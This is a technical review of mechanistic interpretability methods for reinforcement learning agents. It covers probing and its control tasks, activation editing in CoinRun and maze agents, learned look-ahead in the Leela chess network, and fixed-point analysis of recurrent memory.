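Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how, in ForageWorld, the policy head, the value head and the head that reports the agent's position all read the same hidden state. Training may therefore put information there that one head uses and the others ignore.

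It is hard to show that a trained network ignores information in its state. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, trained on solved examples rather than reward. By the final step, linear probes could decode, with about 90% accuracy, facts such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules. But removing the probes' directions from the network's state hurt performance about as much as removing random directions. The network may not have used this information, or it may have stored it in other directions too. Rodrigues and Kang favour the view that the computation is spread widely across the state.

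The T-Maze agent can show this ambiguity too. If its head computes the action from $m + n$ instead of $n$, setting either unit to zero changes no action, although the head uses both. Their effect appears only when both are set to zero.

To see what the head contributes, we can reverse one sign in the original agent's head, so that $z = -n_t$. The original agent always finds the treasure, but the modified agent never does, even though their hidden states are identical at every timestep up to the junction. Every probe therefore gets the same score on both agents, and the mutual information between memory and belief is also the same.

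We can often guess how a competent agent's head uses a piece of information by asking which use would earn reward. This might rule out the reversed head, which earns none, but the guess comes from knowing the task rather than from the hidden state. It is least reliable when an agent fails or pursues something unexpected, which is when people most want an explanation.

A signal's strength in the hidden state is also a poor guide to its role. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read each out in the same way. But the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the layer before, and the hard one for only about 5%. A researcher looking for the strongest patterns could miss the hard property, which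 is half of what the network was trained to compute.

### Three rules that leave the same record

In ordinary mazes the cue appears only once, so different update rules produce identical hidden states. The agent above adds each cue to its memory, but a second agent could overwrite its memory with each new cue, and a third could keep the first cue and ignore the rest. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to show a left cue at the start and a right cue halfway along the corridor.

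| Update rule | $n$ after a left cue, then a right cue | Turn at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Add each cue to memory | 0 | No preference |
| Replace memory with the newest cue | −1 | Right |
| Keep the first cue | +1 | Left |

Knowing what the agent's memory contains in familiar situations may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in a new one. That prediction requires knowing the update rule, which is in the weights and gates of the recurrent core.

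### Different hidden states, identical behaviour

The reversed head showed that the same hidden states can lead to opposite behaviour. The converse is also possible. Take an agent with a linear recurrent core,

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B e_t, \qquad z_t = C h_t,$$

and any invertible matrix $Q$. Build a second agent with weights $A' = QAQ^{-1}$, $B' = QB$ and $C' = CQ^{-1}$, and start it from $h'_0 = Qh_0$. If $h'_{t-1} = Qh_{t-1}$, then

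$$h'_t = QAQ^{-1}Qh_{t-1} + QBe_t = Qh_t, \qquad z'_t = CQ^{-1}Qh_t = z_t.$$

The second agent's hidden state is always $Q$ times the first agent's, but its outputs are exactly the same.

For example, the T-Maze agent could store $m + n$ and $m - n$ instead of $m$ and $n$. The head would then subtract half of the second number from half of the first, which gives $n$ again. The agent would make the same turn as before in every maze, but its memory would hold (2, 0) or (−2, 0). Probes on either of the original units scored 100%, but a probe on the new second unit could do no better than chance because that unit is 0 in both cases.

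Some findings still hold after this change. A linear probe that reads the whole vector does as well as before once it is retrained, because its weights can compensate for $Q$. But a probe fitted to one agent may fail on the other. Findings about which unit stores the cue, how large the signal is, or how similar the hidden states are in two situations may also change.

Something similar can happen within a single agent. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) fits probes to the LSTM of an agent that flies a drone and sometimes temporarily loses control of it. If the probes do worse after an interruption, the memory may have lost information or may now encode it differently. The paper therefore also fits and scores separate probes for each condition.

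Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network without recurrence can vary without changing its outputs. They could even arrange the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. But they also found that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations that reflect the task. Training may therefore rule out many of the stranger representations.

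Nonlinear cores are also more constrained. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks with activation functions such as tanh. They proved that, apart from exceptional cases, two such networks that respond identically to every input have the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order or have their signs reversed. They extended this to networks that run in discrete timesteps, provided that for any two starting states, some input can distinguish them. Not every nonlinear network meets these conditions. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) describes a class whose weights can vary continuously without changing the output.

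Real agents also encounter only the inputs their task produces. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) found that large, structured changes to a recurrent network's weights can leave its behaviour on a task almost unchanged. Neither this result nor the uniqueness theorem covers LSTMs or GRUs. Their gates multiply element by element, so an arbitrary $Q$ would change what they do. The exact argument is therefore limited to linear cores, but the practical problem is wider. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks trained on the same task to similar performance can differ strikingly inside.

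### What the recorded vector leaves out

In the original DRC, a recording of one layer's hidden state omits most of the agent's memory. The heads also receive input through a direct connection from the encoder to the output network, which carries traces of the agent's earlier moves that are visible on the board. The argument for studying only the hidden state therefore does not apply to such a recording, because it assumes that $h_t$ is the agent's whole memory and the heads' only input.

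A record of the hidden state also leaves out the gates. Suppose a memory unit holds +1 both before and after an update. The gates may have preserved the old value or replaced it with a new +1, and the hidden state is the same either way.

Rodrigues and Kang studied a puzzle solver with a slow recurrent state and a fast one. In mazes, probes could decode information about the whole path from both. But from the fourth step on, replacing the fast state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step. Someone who had recorded only the slow state would have found information about the path but missed the state that mattered more during most of the computation.

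### Control tasks for probes

A good score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using a language model called ELMo. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

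$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe could memorise so well that its slightly higher score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective.

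*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. But the value of selectivity depends on how researchers build the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels make this task unrealistically simple. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task.

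The original recipe would fail in the T-Maze. There are only two cues, so a probe on $m$ can learn any label the experimenter assigns to each. Its selectivity would be zero even though $m$ stores the cue perfectly. Assigning a random label to each episode works better, because the probe scores about 50% on new episodes with random labels and 100% with the real ones.

Probing agents that act over many timesteps also requires controls for time and place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind on language models that reason in steps. One gives every state at the same position in the chain the same random label, to measure how much a probe could gain by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In Sokoban, the position could be a square on the board. The agent can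 never push a box off a corner square, so a probe could predict "never" there just by recognising the corner.

The agent's own behaviour can also inflate a probe's score. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested agents on small tasks with known hidden states. Data from random play showed that probe scores in ten of the tasks had been too high because the agent's play favoured a narrow range of states.

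A low probe score is not conclusive either, because a network could in principle use information without storing it in a form that a simple probe can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, so a trained agent is unlikely to work this way.

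Even the highest possible selectivity does not show that the agent uses the information, as the probe on $m$ demonstrates.

### What editing the hidden state adds

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. Such tests can show that an agent uses the information a probe found. Bush and colleagues showed this for the Sokoban agent's plan by editing it.

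But an edit can succeed even when some of what it changes has no effect on behaviour. A probe trained on both $m$ and $n$, with a penalty on large weights, will weight them equally. An edit along the probe's direction changes both units and reverses the turn, although only the change to $n$ has any effect.

An edit can also hide other causes. Suppose the head reads $m + n$ and both units hold +1. Setting $n$ to −10 makes the agent turn right, which might suggest that $n$ alone controls the turn, even though $m$ contributes just as much in normal play. Lampinen and colleagues warn about this kind of error, and add that researchers usually use the same tools to find a signal and to choose what to edit, so they don't test anything those tools missed.

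An edit also does not explain what happens after it. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with a memory of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They edited the memory once, along four directions, to change one object's velocity, and the network continued the altered motion for 12 steps without further observations. The effect of the edit quickly spread through the rest of the memory, so Liu and Chen describe the four directions as a point of entry rather than a self-contained store. Similar edits to an object's position failed their control tests.

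Editing $h_t$ reveals even less about how the agent computed it. The edit replaces the result of the encoder and the memory update, so the experiment would have the same outcome however the agent had computed the original value.

### Questions for a full account

A full account of the agent's behaviour has to explain each component and the loop through the environment. For the original T-Maze agent, these explanations are short.

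| Part | Questions | Answers for the T-Maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Which facts does it extract from the observation, and which does it discard? | It passes on the cue as +1 or −1, and zero when there is no cue. |
| Recurrent core | What makes it write, keep or erase each quantity? Would it do the same in unfamiliar situations? | It adds every cue to both units and never erases anything, so opposite cues cancel. |
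| Hidden and cell states | What does each layer store, in what form, and which parts affect later computation? | Both units store the cue, but only $n$ affects the turn. |
| Policy head | How does it turn stored information into an action, and what else does it read? | It turns left if $n$ is positive and right if $n$ is negative. It reads nothing else. |
| Value head | What does it read, and did training put information in memory for its sake? | This agent has no value head. |
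| Environment | How do the agent's actions change what it observes next? | They have no effect before the junction, because the corridor moves the agent forward. |

For a trained agent, each row can require its own study. The encoder and the policy head are easiest to isolate because neither has memory.

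## From observation to action within one timestep

Explaining the network of an agent without memory means explaining a single pass through its layers, from observation to action. Researchers have traced such passes in agents that play a platform game, navigate mazes or play chess.

### Finding objects in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent has to dodge buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In 2020, researchers studied an agent with five convolutional layers and no memory that took images of 64 by 64 pixels as input. The game paints the agent's velocity into a corner of the image, so a single frame shows how the agent is moving. The coin is the only reward, so the value head in effect estimates the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

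The researchers wanted to know which objects raise or lower this estimate. Let $a$ be the activations of a hidden layer and $F(a)$ the value that the rest of the network computes from them. Multiplying each activation by its gradient can mislead when an effect levels off. Suppose that $F(a) = 0.9\min(a, 1)$ and $a = 3$. The gradient at 3 is zero, so this method gives the activation no credit, although the value would drop from 0.9 to 0 without it. The researchers instead used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from zero to $a$:

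$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. In the example, the average gradient is 0.3 and the attribution is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The attributions always add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

This gives one number for every position in each of the layer's 32 channels, where a channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces. To find patterns, the researchers collected attributions from a few thousand observations in a table $X$, with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. They then approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

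$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\ H \ge 0.$$

This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each row of $H$ is a feature, a mix of channels that tend to matter together, and $W$ gives how strongly each feature is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of $X$. Most of the features consisted almost entirely of one channel.

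They labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. With four features, the method gave coins, buzzsaws and left-moving enemies one feature each, but the fourth responded to both the agent and right-moving enemies. The features also helped explain errors in the value estimate. It once jumped from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. It fell from 94% to 85% when the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, crouching in front of a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

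These attributions started from the value head, so they could not show that the policy head used the same features. The researchers tested this by editing the weights. If $v$ is a feature's direction in the space of channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, which made the agent partly blind to one kind of object. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

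| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| No edit, but buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly caused the failures expected from the feature's label. Removing the enemy feature also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn around. But an agent without the buzzsaw feature still avoided many more buzzsaws than one that could not see them, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Further edits never removed more than about half of this ability without damaging other skills.

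The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the third of the five layers, and only in agents trained on many different game levels. They proposed that such features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomises where objects are but not what they look like, which would explain why the interpretable layer was the one that located objects.

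To test the idea, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged which features were interpretable. On average, they rated 20% of features interpretable with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000 and 84% with 100,000. The agents' completion rate on unfamiliar levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The researchers called their hypothesis highly unproven because the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Two later studies of mazes found readable channels in agents trained on 100,000 levels or more. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, since neither study compared these agents with others trained on few levels.

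### Redirecting an agent in a maze

A network can detect an object without treating it as a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal in a network with 15 convolutional layers, which another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

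A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced all 11 channels' activations with values from a different maze. If the channels encode only the position of the cheese, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The agent's preferred move at the point where the routes separate changed in 11% of mazes when the positions matched and in 40% when they differed. The channels therefore encode mainly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

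Changing a single activation was often enough to redirect the agent. When the researchers set one activation in one of these channels to 5.5, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this with the average probability per step of taking the direct path to the chosen square:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the length of the path and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must also locate the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

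Another edit used the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when added. If these vectors only controlled how strongly the agent pursued each goal, one would expect both to work whether added or subtracted.

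### Several goals in the same channels

A later study revised the idea that each goal has its own channels. Its mazes contained up to three keys, which the agent had to collect in the order blue, green, red to open locks and reach a gem. The agent had five convolutional layers and no memory. The researchers put a different object at the end of the same corridor each time and recorded each channel's average activation as the agent walked towards it. The same channels rose and fell together whichever object was there, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the later convolutional layers. The channels differed mainly in how high their activations were overall.

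This suggested a very simple edit, adding the same number $c$ to every activation in a layer:

$$a' = a + c.$$

The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. With $c = 4.8$ in a late convolutional layer, it took the green key first in 94%. With $c = -5.8$, it took the red key first in 52%.

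The researchers found a likely reason in how activations changed during an episode. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and moved towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. A positive offset therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. But this doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key. In an earlier layer, a small positive offset of 0.3 led to the red key in 75% of trials, so the researchers had to find the effect of each offset by testing it.

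Large offsets may also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal play. A different edit avoided this problem by setting activations to zero, a normal value, in three arms of the maze. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others.

The researchers also trained probes at each layer to predict the agent's current target and the direction it should move.

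| Layer | Accuracy for target | Accuracy for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers concluded that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. The middle rows support this, but the first and last are hard to interpret. Some individual channels in the first layer identified particular objects with over 90% accuracy, so the whole layer probably contains more information about the target than its score of 20% suggests. The last layer produces the action probabilities, so it must carry some information about direction, even though the probe found none.

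### The limits of saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that most affect a network's output. It helps connect an observation to an action, but it does not show which action the agent will take, and it can suggest wrong explanations. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made saliency maps for the cheese-seeking agent. In one maze, the map was bright near the cheese, showing that the cheese affected the output, but the agent moved away from it towards the top-right corner. They considered whether the agent was going to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. If so, an agent already in the corner should turn towards the cheese. When they placed it there, it had a probability of about 51% of moving down and below 10% of moving towards the cheese.

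The sign of an attribution can also mislead. The CoinRun researchers give the example of a value estimate that should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where a coin and a long wall usually appear together. The network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and the estimate would be the same when both are present. In the second case, an attribution map would correctly show the wall lowering the estimate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that walls are bad for the agent.

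### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network without memory, such as the Sokoban ResNet Bush and colleagues tested, has to do any multi-step reasoning in successive layers. The most detailed evidence of such reasoning comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose neural network normally guides a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the network chose its moves without this search. It had been trained to match the moves the search preferred.

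The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads move information between squares. At the end, the policy head computes each move's logit from only two vectors, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square where it lands.

A chess player would solve many tactical puzzles by looking ahead. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the Leela network would represent White's second move, the third overall, at the h4 square. To exclude puzzles that simple rules of thumb might solve, they selected 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller network did not.

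They tested the idea with activation patching. To get a second position for each puzzle, they made many small random changes to the board and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of the smaller, weaker network. This makes patching more likely to find the computations that the weaker network lacks. Each patch replaced one square's vector at one layer in the original position with the corresponding vector from the changed position. They then measured the fall in the log-odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

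At layer 10, replacing the vector for the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between these two squares to zero, leaving the head's other 4,095 weights in place. The log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing all the other weights instead had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the paths of particular pieces. When the heads matching the piece that makes the third move were blocked from using its landing square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of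 puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the first one. But the evidence came from puzzles that Leela solved, which left open how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play and whether it compares different lines.

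*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) confirmed the main result and extended it. Probes could recover some information about the seventh move, though much less than about the third. The same head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move, but it mattered more in some patterns of moves than others, and more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line, which suggests that it was evaluating both lines. Cruz could not determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

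### When the network computes the answer but does not play it

A more serious qualification comes from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which obtains a move from every layer of Leela by feeding that layer's activations to the policy head as if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In a tournament between these versions, the chess rating rose from 351 using the input alone to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network.

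In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network had represented the winning line without playing it. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final feed-forward layer must have replaced it. The correct solution usually involved sacrificing a piece, whereas the network tended to play a quiet move.

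The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They edited the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the edited network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause of the problem, because the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average when the researchers ran it. They have not worked out how the late layers implement the preference for safe play.

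An account of Leela's look-ahead could therefore be correct and still predict the wrong move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced computations through an entire Leela network to find such conflicts. The researchers trained a substitute for every attention and feed-forward layer. Each substitute has units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded to the same thing, on a scale of 1 to 5. Features scored 4.15 in the feed-forward layers and 3.73 in the attention layers, compared with 2.05 for the network's original feed-forward units. The researchers then removed features one at a time and measured the effects on later features and the final move.

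In one position, the queen could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced this error to features that gave too much weight to defence around one of White's pawns. They also found that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel, and that information about each move gradually collects on the squares where it starts and ends. The method covers all the layers, but the explanation of the missed checkmate comes from a case study of a single position.

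The depth of a computation can also change without any change to the weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a chess network trained to imitate people. One of its inputs is the rating of the player to imitate. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average depth at which they affected a move:

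$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l},$$

where $m_l$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $l$ on the move's logit. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. Other moves also shifted, including blunders that became less likely as the rating rose, so the network's growing confidence in a move cannot explain the effect. A circuit found at one rating may not be in the same place at another.

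### What the policy head and value head need

In 97.0% of the puzzles where Leela dropped the correct move, its value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. The policy and value heads use the same 15 layers, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the value head received the board after the move and so had less to compute. Even so, the result shows that a network's choice of action can conflict with its estimate of the outcome.

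The heads also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor, which chooses actions, needs only enough information to accept or reject the current part. The critic, which predicts future reward, needs the number of parts left. It can give the same prediction for a good part and a defective one, so its information is not enough to choose an action.

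Many agents use one encoder for both jobs. Garcin and colleagues compared such agents with agents that had a separate encoder for each job, on a benchmark of 16 games. They measured the mutual information between the features and several quantities. The table shows how separate encoders changed these measurements, relative to a shared encoder, for a widely used training algorithm.

| What the features carry information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
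|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Features that identify the training level can encourage an agent to memorise levels. Garcin and colleagues proved that the difference between the actor's average return on its training levels and on all possible levels is at most

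$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A; L)$ is the information the actor's features carry about the level, and $D$ depends on the range of possible returns. The critic has more reason to identify the level, because future reward depends on what comes later in it. Separating the encoders lets the critic keep this information without giving it to the actor. Agents with separate encoders performed better than agents with a shared encoder and four times as many weights.

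The actor's features also carried more information about future reward, even though nothing trained them to predict it. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's encoder kept about the same share of the available information as before, but the observations contained more. The critic's predictions help determine which actions training makes more likely, so they had changed what the agent did and therefore what it observed. A value head can thus shape an agent's behaviour during training even if deleting it afterwards would not affect how the agent acts.

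The Sokoban agent's heads share even their 256-unit output layer, so a feature found there may serve mainly the value head.

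## How information is carried from one timestep to the next

The hidden state can carry an observation's effect to an action many timesteps later only if every update in between preserves that effect. Researchers who want to explain the recurrent core therefore have to work out what each update writes into memory, what it keeps or changes, and what the heads later read from it.

### The influence of an old observation

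One way to measure this is to ask how much the logits $z_t$ would change if the agent had received a slightly different observation $k$ timesteps earlier. If the heads read only $h_t$ and all other observations stay the same, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_t}}_{\text{head}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t-k+1}}{\partial h_{t-k}}}_{k\ \text{updates}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial e_{t-k}}}_{\text{write}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial e_{t-k}}{\partial x_{t-k}}}_{\text{encoder}}.$$

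From right to left, the factors describe how the encoder turns a change in the observation into a change in the features, the core writes that change into memory, $k$ updates carry it forward, and the head converts it into a change in the logits. If the product is zero, the factors help to show why. The encoder may have discarded the information, the core may never have written it to memory, an update may have erased it, or the head may not use it.

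In a single memory unit that follows the rule $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + e_t$, each update multiplies an observation's remaining effect by $\lambda$, so small differences in $\lambda$ have a large effect over a long episode. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, 12% of an observation's effect is left after 20 timesteps, because $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, 82% is left.

In an LSTM, the forget gate acts as $\lambda$ on the direct path through the cell state. Its value changes between timesteps, and the other gates add indirect paths. With many units, each factor is a matrix, and different patterns of activity fade at different rates. For example, the Sokoban agent has both long-term and short-term channels and transfers information between them.

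Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, applied this derivative to agents with seven types of memory. The agents played ten simple games, each in one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it. Let $Q_n(a)$ be the future reward that the agent predicts for action $a$ at timestep $n$. The share of influence that belongs to the observation at timestep $t$ is

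$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{x_t} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{x_i} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}.$$

Wang and colleagues found that observations from the whole episode influenced the agent in every game, even in the fully visible games, where the latest observation contains everything the agent needs. They also showed that unfamiliar observations can contaminate the memory and disturb the agent's actions long afterwards. An account of the memory update therefore has to cover both the information the agent needs and the irrelevant information it fails to discard.

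However, as with the gradients in CoinRun, these derivatives can badly underestimate the effect of a large change. Suppose a forget gate has the value $\sigma(10 - 20r)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that keeps gates between 0 and 1, and $r$ is 1 if the observation contains a reset signal and 0 otherwise. Without the signal, the gate is saturated (very close to 0 or 1), with a value of 0.99995 and a derivative with respect to $r$ of about −0.0009. Extrapolating from this derivative suggests that the signal would lower the gate to about 0.999, but it actually lowers the gate to 0.00005, which wipes the memory. To find such effects, a researcher has to replace the observation and run the network again.

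### Fixed points and attractors

The derivative product describes one episode at a time. Fixed-point analysis looks instead for memory states that an update leaves unchanged, and uses them to map what the network does from any nearby state. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed the standard method. The researcher holds the input constant, often at zero, and measures how far one update moves the hidden state:

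$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, 0) - h \rVert^2.$$

The researcher starts from many states the network has visited and adjusts each one by gradient descent to minimize $q$, without changing the weights. States where $q$ reaches zero are fixed points, and those where it is small but not zero are slow points. Slow points are also useful because the memory hardly changes there during the task.

The next step is to compute the derivative matrix $J = \partial F / \partial h$ at each point. Each eigenvector of $J$ is a pattern of activity that an update scales by its eigenvalue. A small disturbance along a pattern dies away if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is close to 1. If every disturbance dies away, the point is an attractor, and nearby states move towards it. If disturbances die away along some patterns and grow along others, the point is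 a saddle, which often lies on the boundary between two attractors.

A one-unit memory for the T-Maze shows how this works. Let

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + c_t),$$

where the cue $c_t$ is +1 for left, −1 for right and 0 at all other times. When there is no cue, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. The derivative is 2 at the middle point, so any small deviation doubles. At the outer points it is 0.17, so they are attractors. A left cue moves the memory from 0 to 0.76, and later updates bring it to 0.96, where it stays until the agent reaches the junction.

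This memory never loses the cue, yet after 20 updates the derivative of $h$ with respect to the cue is below $10^{-15}$. A slightly weaker left cue would have led to the same attractor, so small changes to the cue have no lasting effect, but reversing the cue reverses the agent's turn. Someone relying on the derivative would wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten the cue.

The map of fixed points also helps predict what would happen if a right cue followed the left one. The second cue would lower the memory from 0.96 to 0.72. That is still above zero, so the memory would climb back to 0.96 and the agent would turn left, following the rule "keep the first cue".

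Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three independent bits. Brief pulses on three inputs set each bit to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single growing pattern. To check that the network used the saddles, they gradually strengthened a pulse meant to flip one bit. The network's state passed closer to a saddle each time before returning, until the pulse was strong enough to move it to the other attractor.

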